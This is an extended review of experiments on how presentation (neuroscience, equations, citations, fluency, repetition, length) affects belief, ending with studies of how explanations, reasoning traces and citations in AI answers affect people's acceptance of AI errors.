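Väth and colleagues reported two further tests in 2024. The first grew out of a lecture on good scientific practice at the University of Göttingen. Between 2008 and 2022, each of 887 biology and biochemistry students received a slip of paper with one explanation of the curse of knowledge and rated it from −2 to +2.

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
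|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding neuroscience barely raised how satisfying these students found the circular explanation, and it made the good one less satisfying. The gap between the two ratings shrank from 0.87 points to 0.21. The students became worse at telling the explanations apart, mainly because they rated the good one lower rather than because the circular one seemed more credible.

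The experiment used a single finding, and results varied between year groups. A clear pattern emerged only after about 400 students had taken part, which is a reason for caution about smaller experiments, such as the 2008 one with 22 students.

The second test was an online experiment with all 18 findings and 430 participants, who ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among participants with less expertise, even though Väth and colleagues always put it in a separate sentence. This is some evidence against Weisberg and colleagues' idea that a separate sentence makes it easier for readers to recognise the neuroscience as irrelevant.

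Unlike the 2008 study, the online experiment found no sign that adding neuroscience raised ratings of circular explanations more than ratings of good ones. If it raises both equally, people rate explanations more generously but are just as able to tell good ones from circular ones. However, Väth and colleagues had hoped for 1,000 participants and got fewer than half that number, which makes this kind of difference hard to detect.

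The ratings also depended only weakly on the quality of the explanation. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, and even some experts gave circular explanations two or three points. When readers respond so weakly to quality, a small advantage in presentation can offset a good part of the difference.

### Brain images

Brain images influence readers much less than is commonly believed. The belief dates from experiments published in 2008, in which readers thought the scientific reasoning in an article was better when a brain image accompanied it. Several later attempts to replicate this failed. Bennett and McLaughlin cite an analysis that pooled the original data with ten replications and found a difference of 0.07 points on a four-point scale. Weisberg and colleagues describe another experiment in which images added nothing to explanations that already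 contained neuroscience text.

Brain images have a reputation for being persuasive partly because people misread a 2008 study. Farah and Hook note in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* that people sometimes cite this study of irrelevant neuroscience as evidence about brain images, although it did not test any.

Images may have more effect when readers can compare versions with and without them. In an experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, a brain image raised ratings by half a standard deviation among people who had already seen a version without one. It made no difference for people who saw the image first. Someone reading a single chatbot answer has no plain version to compare it with, but the raters who help train chatbots often judge two answers side by side.

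Researchers who change several features at once can't tell which one caused the effect. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, criticised a study of articles on educational topics for this reason. The articles with added neuroscience were also longer and had more images, so the length or images might have made them seem more credible.

### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that researchers there were using equations to make papers look impressive. To test whether this works, he recruited 200 American adults online for *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), all of whom reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read two abstracts from published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson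 added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Nothing in either abstract corresponded to the effects or the symbols.

Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100 and gave the abstract with the equation 4.7 points more on average. The advantage depended on the participants' field.

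| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage of the added equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two results are statistically significant, and the medical group is too small to say much about. Experience of reading research did not help, as participants who had read over 100 reports favoured the equation at least as strongly as those who had read 10 to 100.

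Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training can't evaluate the equation and so give it the benefit of the doubt, but acknowledges that the groups may differ in other ways. The mathematicians, scientists and engineers were the best placed to notice that the sentence made no sense, yet on average they took off only about one point for it, which is indistinguishable from zero. Authors have little reason to leave out nonsense if experts don't mark it down and everyone else rates the work several points higher.

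The look of the equation may not have been what impressed people. The added sentence also claims that the researchers developed a model, and readers who believe this may reasonably conclude that they did more work. A version that mentioned the model without showing an equation would help separate the two explanations. The neuroscience experiments have the same problem, since "brain scans indicate" implies that researchers scanned people's brains.

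### False claims that cite scientists

*Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021) tested entirely false claims, whereas the experiments described so far used real psychological findings and published research, with only a poor explanation or added sentence. In the first two experiments, participants read an article claiming that a government had created the fictional "Valza Virus" in a laboratory and then covered it up. In one version, scientists at prominent universities described studies that supposedly proved this. The other version relied on activists. A third experiment used an article claiming that genetically modified crops cause tumours.

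Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how credible, convincing and likely to be true the article was, and answered questions about their trust in science. The table shows estimated belief for people one standard deviation above and below the average level of trust.

| Experiment | Trust in science | Article cites scientists | Article cites activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus, 532 online workers | High | 3.77 | 2.90 |
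| | Low | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| Virus, 472 people from a representative sample | High | 3.48 | 2.83 |
| | Low | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| Modified crops, 605 online workers | High | 3.59 | 2.98 |
| | Low | 3.96 | 3.77 |

Citing scientists raised belief by 0.6 to 0.9 points among people with high trust in science and made little difference to the others. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that trust in science makes people vulnerable to pseudoscience. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that people with high trust were sceptical of the activists and lost that scepticism when the article cited scientists. Even then, they did not believe the false claim more than people with low trust did. O'Brien and colleagues have also cautioned, in remarks quoted by The Journalist's Resource, that they are not calling trust in science risky.

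The comparison between participants with high and low trust in science is also less secure than it looks. Participants answered the trust questions after reading the article, which could have influenced their answers. Also, five of the eight trust statements are worded against science, so agreeing with them lowers the score. Someone who strongly agreed with every statement would score 5 for belief in the article and (3 × 5 + 5 × 1) / 8 = 2.5 for trust, which is almost exactly one standard deviation below the average in the first experiment. Some participants who seemed to believe the article despite low trust may therefore just have been agreeable or careless. This would not explain why citing scientists made a difference, because participants were randomly assigned to the versions.

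Citing scientists affected decisions about sharing as well as ratings. In the first experiment, O'Brien and colleagues asked participants to vote on whether a teacher should email the article to a class. Among people with high trust, the estimated chance of a vote in favour was 76% if the article cited scientists and 59% if it cited activists. For the article about modified crops, the figures were 78% and 49%. In the representative sample, the effect of citing scientists on sharing did not depend significantly on trust.

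People who knew more about research methods believed the articles less. In a fourth experiment, with 382 participants, reminding people of the value of critical evaluation lowered belief, while reminding them of the value of trusting science did not. Every article was false, so any drop in belief counted as an improvement, whether the reminder made people more discerning or made them doubt everything they read. Distinguishing between the two would require an experiment that includes true articles.

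These results should be applied to formatting with caution, because O'Brien and colleagues kept both articles informal in style and changed who was speaking and what research they claimed to have done. University scientists with laboratory studies are better evidence about a virus than activists are, if the scientists and studies exist, so it is reasonable to trust them more. A fabricated citation in a chatbot's answer misleads readers through the same habit of trust.

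### Long words and official phrasing

Most undergraduates admit to having chosen more complex vocabulary to seem intelligent, according to *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006). But in three experiments that varied the complexity of texts, Oppenheimer found that the more complex a text was, the less intelligent readers thought its author was. A likely reason is that complex text has lower processing fluency, meaning it is harder to read.

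Väth and colleagues take a similar view of scientific writing. They cite research by Silas and colleagues on COVID-19 vaccines and by Bullock and colleagues on jargon to argue that clear, simple information works better in the end than pompous language. They also repeat a warning from Silas and colleagues that misinformation might use technical language to persuade people, so they evidently don't think readers always see through it.

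The researchers changed different things, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict the research on neuroscience and equations. Oppenheimer made the wording of a text more complex. Eriksson added a sentence that seemed to report extra work, and the neuroscience versions seemed to offer an extra cause. In their jargon experiment, Weisberg and colleagues, like Oppenheimer, changed the wording. They replaced plain terms for the brain with technical ones, and ratings stayed the same. On this evidence, readers give credit for what looks like extra substance and little or none for difficult vocabulary.

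The outcomes also differ. Oppenheimer's readers judged the author's intelligence, which is not the same as believing what the author wrote. Ratings and opinions do not always match, as the message-length experiment by Wood and colleagues showed. A reader could find a writer pretentious and still accept the writer's figure for a drug dose.

*Pretentious Writing*, an advice piece from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, suggests that people write "prior to" instead of "before" because it sounds more authoritative. It also pokes fun at police officers for adding "on his person" when they report that a suspect carried a pistol. These examples illustrate why writers might choose official phrasing, but they don't show whether readers find it more believable.

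None of the experiments above varied official style by itself, but they suggest how it might affect belief. An official phrase such as "prior to" adds no information, so like Oppenheimer's long words it should add little to a writer's credibility and may reduce it. A document number or an agency's name implies that an institution stands behind the text, much like the university scientists in the virus article, so it should raise belief, especially among people who trust the institution. A direct test would present the same true and false claims in plain language, in official phrasing, and in plain language under an agency's name.

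## Do easy reading, numbered lists and length make a claim more believable?

Difficult wording seems to do little for a text's credibility, and a well-known theory holds that easy text is more believable. Psychologists have tested this theory by changing the colour of statements, rewording them, or showing them more than once. Repetition reliably makes people believe statements somewhat more. The evidence for clear type is much weaker, and recent attempts to reproduce early results on colour and wording have failed. Longer texts and texts with more arguments can also impress people, though probably not because they are easier to read.

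### How ease could turn into belief

According to the theory, someone who isn't sure whether glass flows is more likely to believe that it does after reading the claim in large, clear type. The type makes the sentence easy to read, and the reader notices the ease but not its cause. Without better evidence, the reader takes the ease to mean that the claim is familiar, and a familiar claim is probably one that other people have made and believed.

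The ease of taking in a statement can be a reasonable guide to its truth, as Reber and Unkelbach argue. In the published *Peer Review File* for a meta-analysis on repeated statements, reviewers point out that ease goes along with coherence, agreement with what one knows, and wide support from others. Readers go wrong when they mistake the ease of reading a font for ease that comes from one of these.

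The reviewers add that people give less weight to ease once they attribute it to something incidental, whether or not they are right about the cause. This could limit the effect of layout. Headings and numbered points are easy to notice, and most readers know that writers use them to make a text easier to follow. A reader who thinks "this is clear because it's well organised" may not treat the clarity as a sign of truth.

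### Clear and faint type

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) found that people were slightly more likely to judge statements true when they were easier to see. The experiment asked 229 students to judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which were highly visible, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were less so. Students called the highly visible statements true more often than chance, and the fainter ones about as often as chance. The effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly half the average effect of adding irrelevant neuroscience to a text.

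Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2007) proposed in *Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth* that readers respond more to a change in how easy text is to read than to the ease itself. They showed people a series of statements in high or low contrast, followed by one in either the same contrast or the other. People rated high-contrast statements as more likely to be true than low-contrast ones only when the contrast had just changed. Their explanation is that people get used to a constant level of ease and stop treating it as informative. If so, a document that is equally clear throughout would gain little credibility from its clarity.

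Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tested the idea again in two online studies, one of them preregistered, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. They varied how many statements in a row had the same contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer, whether or not the contrast had just changed. Aktepe and Heck then combined their results with the published studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

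In these studies, clear type made statements easier to read, as the theory requires, but did not make readers more likely to believe them. A defender of the theory could reply that reading quickly is not the same as feeling that the reading is easy. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) argue that response times are a poor measure of ease because they combine the time taken to see a statement with the time taken to understand it. But anyone who accepts this needs another way to measure ease before testing whether it causes belief.

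### Concrete wording

An early result on wording was no more reliable. In 2010, Hansen and Wänke reported that people found statements more believable when they were worded concretely. For example, "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" seemed more likely to be true than "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". (Both are false, since Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote it.) The average effect was 0.48 standard deviations, which is surprisingly large for such a small change. But the study had only 46 participants, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.78.

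Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with advice from the original researchers and a preregistered plan. They analysed answers from 246 people on paper and 220 online. The effects were 0.08 on paper and 0.11 online, neither reliably different from zero. In the paper version, concrete statements averaged 3.57 on a six-point scale and abstract ones 3.54. Each sample had a better than 95% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original. A small benefit is still possible, since the confidence intervals reach 0.18 and 0.22.

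Rhyme may have a larger effect on belief. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of 40 articles, summarises a study in which people judged aphorisms more accurate when they rhymed. This finding has little bearing on technical reports, which rarely rhyme.

### Repetition

The evidence for repetition is much stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, people read statements and later rated the truth of some of them mixed with new ones. Repeated statements scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than new ones (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), after a correction for small studies tending to report larger effects. If ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher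 than one of a new statement about 60% of the time. The effect occurs with trivia, news headlines and marketing claims, even among people who know the relevant facts. It is less consistent for extremely implausible statements and for headlines phrased as questions.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked about them a week later. Belief kept rising with more repetitions, but the largest increase came from seeing a statement a second time.

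Repeating a claim within one text can make readers doubt it. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper article stated up to seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty. Repetition tended to increase belief in the claim, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which reduced their belief. A report that repeats its conclusion in a summary, a table and a closing section is more like this article than like a list of trivia.

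### Why the effect of repetition may not extend to layout

Vogel and colleagues tested the effects of repetition and clear type together. Textbook accounts often treat the two as producing the same feeling. If that were right, the strong evidence for repetition would also support an effect of layout. Participants first read a set of trivia statements. They then saw paraphrases of these mixed with new statements, half in high contrast and half in low, and rated either how true or how pretty each one was on a six-point scale. The paraphrases repeated a statement's meaning but not its appearance. In the second experiment, participants learned which rating to give only after the statement had disappeared.

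| Judgment | Effect of repetition | Effect of high contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, first experiment | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| Truth, second experiment | +0.82 | +0.24 |
| Prettiness, first experiment | None detected | +1.00 |
| Prettiness, second experiment | +0.16 | +1.28 |

Contrast had only a small effect on belief but a large one on judgments of appearance. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people treat ease of understanding as relevant to truth and ease of seeing as relevant to looks. Their low-contrast text was very faint, with a contrast ratio below 1.5; the minimum for ordinary text in web accessibility guidelines is 4.5. If making barely legible text properly legible raises belief by a quarter of a point at most, the difference between two readable designs probably matters even less.

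The reviewers in the *Peer Review File* object to this kind of comparison because nobody checked that repetition and contrast felt equally easy, so repetition may have been the stronger treatment. This is a fair objection to general claims about types of ease. But contrast had little effect on judgments of truth even though participants clearly noticed it, as their prettiness ratings changed by a point or more.

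People can also learn to treat clear type and repetition differently. Unkelbach's training made people distrust both. Vogel and colleagues describe a later study by Silva and colleagues that used similar training but then varied type contrast and repetition at the same time. Those participants distrusted clear type but still believed repeated statements.

Ease may not be the reason repetition makes statements more believable. Unkelbach and Rom found that reading "Othello was the last opera of Verdi" helped people process the contradictory statement "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi" faster, but made them less likely to believe it. If ease produced belief, they should have believed it more. Unkelbach and Rom propose that repetition strengthens the connections between ideas in memory, and that people believe a statement when it matches those connections. Clear type doesn't create such connections,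 and a heading does only if it repeats the claim. Vogel and colleagues reply that matching a statement to memory is itself a kind of ease, which reading speed doesn't measure. On either view, any ease that matters comes from a statement's meaning.

### Whether ease overrides knowledge

A cue that influences people only when they don't know the answer is less dangerous than one that stops them from using what they know. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, compare two models of how repetition affects belief that differ on this point. Both models include a probability k that a person knows whether a statement is true, a probability r that they accept it because it feels familiar or easy, and a probability g that they otherwise guess "true". In the knowledge-first model, people rely on the feeling only when they don't know the answer, while in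 the feeling-first model, they use their knowledge only if the feeling hasn't already led them to accept the statement.

The models make different predictions about the gap between the hit rate H and the false acceptance rate F:

Knowledge first: H − F = k

Feeling first: H − F = (1 − r)k

This example uses invented values of k = 0.4 and g = 0.5, with r = 0 for new statements and r = 0.3 for repeated ones.

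| | H | F | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statements | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Repeated, knowledge first | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Repeated, feeling first | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

In both the knowledge-first and feeling-first models, people accept true statements at the same rate, because they reject a true statement only if knowledge, feeling and guess all fail to support it. Only false statements can therefore show whether the feeling overrides knowledge. Schmidt and Heck's three experiments favoured the feeling-first model, in which repetition makes people worse at telling true from false. However, the knowledge-first model could also fit the data if people know different amounts about true and false statements. Likewise, a formatting experiment that uses only correct answers cannot show whether a layout overrides people's knowledge or just makes up for the lack of it.

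### Lists, headings and charts

Research on visual ease offers little direct guidance on lists and headings. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025) note in *Processing of veracity cues* that most existing studies changed the font and background colours of isolated statements or headlines. Numbering and headings separate points and show how they relate. If this makes the content easier to understand, it could affect belief more than colour does, even when the claims are false.

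But better understanding can also expose a weak argument. In the glass report, statement 1.1 is that glass creeps at ambient temperature, and statement 1.2 is that this explains the thickness of old panes. Separating the two makes it easier for a reader to ask whether glass creeps fast enough to explain the thickness. A good test of lists would therefore present the same true and false claims as a paragraph and as a numbered list, and include some arguments with a missing step. Bold type might have a different effect, since it draws attention to some claims and away from their qualifications.

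Tal and Wansink reported in 2016 that adding a trivial chart, with no new information, to a text greatly increased the share of readers who believed that a medicine worked. They attributed this to the association of charts with science. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2018) describes four replications with 623 participants in total. Text with the chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and in some of the experiments it was less persuasive. The chart did seem to help people understand slightly better how well the medicine worked. Similarly, decorative pictures left belief unchanged in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, although the researchers had presumed that the pictures made statements easier to process.

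Readability might affect whether people act on advice more than whether they believe it. In an experiment by Song and Schwarz, summarised in *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, people read instructions for an exercise or a recipe. When the font was hard to read, they expected the task to take more time and skill, and they were less willing to do it. They may still have thought the advice was equally good in both fonts. A clear layout might therefore make the recommended steps look easier, and so increase reliance on an answer without making it more credible.

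Some psychologists have suggested that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully, which would imply that an easy layout makes them less careful. Alter found that people were more likely to reconsider their first answer when the questions were in a hard-to-read font. Antes and colleagues report that later research has cast doubt on how robust this effect is. Any benefit may come from unusual text attracting attention. Making AI answers harder to read would be an unpromising way to get people to check them.

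### More arguments and more words

A numbered list also shows at a glance how many points a writer has. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo tested whether the number alone persuades people. They gave 168 students either three or nine arguments for a comprehensive exam, all strong or all weak, and told them either that the exam might affect them or that it would not. The number of arguments had more influence on students who were told the exam would not affect them, while the quality had more influence on those who were told it might.

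In a pilot study with 46 students, those with nothing at stake agreed more with three strong arguments plus three weak ones than with the three strong ones alone. For students with something at stake, the weak arguments added nothing. So padding a good case with weak points may persuade inattentive readers without putting off attentive ones, at least in the short term.

Petty and Cacioppo's students could reasonably have thought that nine reasons were better than three, but it is harder to justify being swayed by extra words that carry no information. Goldberg and colleagues tested the effect of such padding in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, a study at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They lengthened reviews of submitted papers with a large amount of uninformative text, then randomly assigned authors and reviewers at the conference to rate the quality of either the original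 reviews or the padded ones. The padded reviews were rated about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

The raters were researchers who read and write this kind of document themselves, so they were better placed than most readers to notice padding. Expertise evidently doesn't always stop readers from being swayed by length. Weisberg and colleagues likewise found that empty psychological wording raised the ratings of explanations, in their case among readers without special training. Ease of reading probably doesn't explain either result, because padding makes a text slower to read. Raters may instead take length as a sign of effort, which it often is when the writer is a person.

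Neither experiment shows that padding makes people believe a claim. Someone can think a review is thorough and still disagree with its criticism. The message-length experiment by Wood and colleagues is more relevant because it measured opinions.

### Jargon and ease

In the experiments on neuroscience and equations, ratings rose because the text appeared to have more substance, not because its wording was difficult. The idea that easy reading makes text believable therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that technical language, which is harder to read, can raise a text's standing.

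In studies of reading ease, participants usually judge whether a single unfamiliar statement is true, while in studies of jargon they judge the quality of a text or its author. A reader could think an expert wrote a note about "viscous creep" without becoming more confident that glass flows.

A document can also be easy to read but hard to evaluate. The glass report consists of short numbered statements, so its conclusion is easy to find, but few readers could evaluate its technical terms. Such a text might be persuasive because readers understand what it claims but cannot see what is wrong with it. This is only a conjecture, but researchers could test it by writing the same true and false claims in plain or technical words, each as a paragraph or a numbered list. They could then ask readers separately whether the claims are true and how expert the writer seems. If the conjecture is right,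 false claims should gain the most belief when presented as a technical list. If only ease of reading matters, the plain list should do best.

Readers might respond to difficult text in opposite ways if, like Unkelbach's participants, they learn from experience what it indicates. Someone who got most of their reliable information from textbooks and scientific papers could have learned to trust technical prose, while someone who mostly sees it in skin cream advertisements could have learned to distrust it.

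## When an AI answer looks expert, do people accept its errors?

Most experiments on human-written text asked people to rate it, but people who consult a chatbot are usually making a decision. Several recent experiments therefore show people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and record which ones they accept. In two of them, people accepted 54% and 78% of the wrong answers even when these came with no explanation or sources. Adding an explanation makes people agree with an AI more often, but does not clearly make them worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Citations raise trust ratings, and links to real sources seem to help people catch errors. Studies of page design and explanation format have found no detectable effect on trust.

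### Adding an explanation

Language models usually add supporting details to their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call these details an explanation, whether or not they reflect how the model reached its answer. To find out how explanations affect decisions, the researchers asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants had help from Theta, a fictional AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Participants did not know that half the answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others came with a one-paragraph explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

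The table gives the share of cases in which participants' final answer matched Theta's. The last two columns show discrimination (d′) and general willingness to accept (c), calculated from these percentages using signal-detection formulas.

| Form of Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
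| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

People agreed with wrong bare answers more often than with correct ones, which is why d′ is negative. Presentation can't explain this, because the bare answers had hardly any. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers already sounded more plausible. Participants also saw Theta's answer before giving their own, so some would have given the same wrong answer without it. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

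Explanations raised agreement with the AI's right answers by 11 points and with its wrong answers by 4.6 points. The second figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so the true effect could be zero. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explanations increase agreement in general than that they make people accept more errors. People did not get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they became more inclined to accept answers overall (as measured by the response criterion, c).

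The explanations also made people less inclined to question what they had read. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one. With an explanation, their confidence in their final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. This fits Chaiken's idea that people stop checking once they feel confident enough.

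Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory answers and 83% of the other wrong answers that came with explanations. Some people evidently read critically, but most still accepted the self-contradictory answers. The difference in agreement might partly reflect the questions themselves, because only three had contradictory explanations and the contradictions arose by accident.

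### Does longer reasoning persuade more?

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This happened both when a short explanation replaced a bare statement and when a long explanation replaced a short one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of these matched the model's. When participants chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Being more sceptical would not have helped these participants much, because they didn't know enough to correct the model.

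Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied people who knew something the AI did not. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and predicted whether candidates should be hired. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI lacked this rating. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. They earned money for correct decisions.

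One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw one line of reasoning that led to it, and a third saw three.

| Reasoning | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, extra information | Improvement in accuracy with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

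When participants had the extra rating, seeing any reasoning raised their agreement by about four points, and seeing three times as much reasoning made no detectable further difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to make less use of what only they knew. The smaller improvements in the last column support this, but they probably exaggerate the harm, because participants who saw reasoning also did slightly better on the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was a good idea, and so had less room to improve.

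The results on length may conflict less than they seem to. The short explanations that Steyvers and colleagues used were only a sentence or two, whereas the brief version in the hiring experiment already contained a complete argument. The effect of length could level off once readers have seen something that looks like a reason. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and a person can go from 70% to 80% confident in an answer without changing a decision. In both experiments, the longer versions contained more reasons as well as more words, so the padded peer reviews that Goldberg and colleagues tested are better evidence about length alone, although that study measured only perceived quality.

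### Explanations for problems people can't solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. These participants would probably be able to follow an explanation but rarely solve the problem, and people who can solve a problem themselves have little need of an explanation. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

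The study had five conditions with about 25 people in each. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a defence of the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. The table adds d′ and c to the rates that Palod and colleagues report.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Correct judgments |
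|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 56.2% |
| Defence of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 60.4% |

(The last column does not always match the acceptance rates exactly, because the paper's tables differ slightly from one another.)

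Palod and colleagues describe reasoning traces and defences of the answer as "persuasive but not informative". They conclude that only arguments both for and against the answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures fit this conclusion poorly. Participants who saw only the answer did little better than guessing, and d′, a measure of that ability, was higher with every kind of explanation. Compared with participants who saw only the answer, those who also saw the reasoning trace accepted right answers much more often and wrong answers about as often. Only those who saw the defence accepted wrong answers more often, by about four points.

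Palod and colleagues also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It too was highest when participants saw only the answer, at 47%, compared with 41% to 44% in the other conditions. They attributed this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they recruited people with limited knowledge for every condition.

The study is too small to show that explanations helped, either. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per condition, the margin of error on a difference between two values of d′ is about ±0.5, and the largest difference from the answer-alone condition is 0.42. The true margin is probably wider, because each person made several of the judgments. The result is weak evidence that explanations can carry some useful information, even for readers who can't solve the problem.

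Participants said that 83% of the defences helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 57% of the reasoning traces, even though the traces came from the model that produced the answer and the defences came from a different model. When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they called a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. However, they rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

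### Wrong answers with convincing explanations

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) considered the risk that someone might deliberately make an AI system's errors look credible. Their 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI answer and an explanation of a few sentences. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating, such as the explanation, their own knowledge, or their general view of AI.

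In about 65% of cases, participants said they based their rating on the explanation. Trust in these cases averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, not a significant difference. When participants relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The near-tie overstates how easily people were misled, because the comparison left out ratings that participants attributed to their own knowledge. Participants who spotted an error would often have given that reason, so the remaining ratings were more likely to come from people who had noticed nothing wrong. Across all ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones.

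The researchers had also used language models to rate how trustworthy each explanation seemed and discarded the lowest-scoring ones, so the results apply to errors with unusually credible explanations. Because participants only rated their trust, the study can't show how many wrong answers they would have acted on.

On easy questions, people trusted right answers more than wrong ones, with average ratings of 4.98 and 3.69, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine, where the averages were 5.10 for wrong answers and 4.76 for right ones. In mathematics and logic, they trusted right answers more by about a point. This is roughly what the vigilance theory predicts, and it means that people are least protected from wrong answers on the kind of question they are most likely to take to an expert.

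Participants with less formal education distinguished less between right and wrong answers. Their ratings of the two differed by 0.19 points, compared with almost 0.6 among people with a bachelor's or master's degree. Although three quarters of the answers were wrong, average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session.

### Citations that few people check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, isolated the effect of citations more cleanly than most studies do. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a website the researchers had built. The replies were at most three sentences long and had no citations, one, or five. Each citation was a small numeral that showed a web address when the reader hovered over it. Some participants got relevant addresses, and others got random ones taken from earlier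 participants' questions.

On a scale from 1 to 10, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five was not significant. Having any citations raised trust modestly, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

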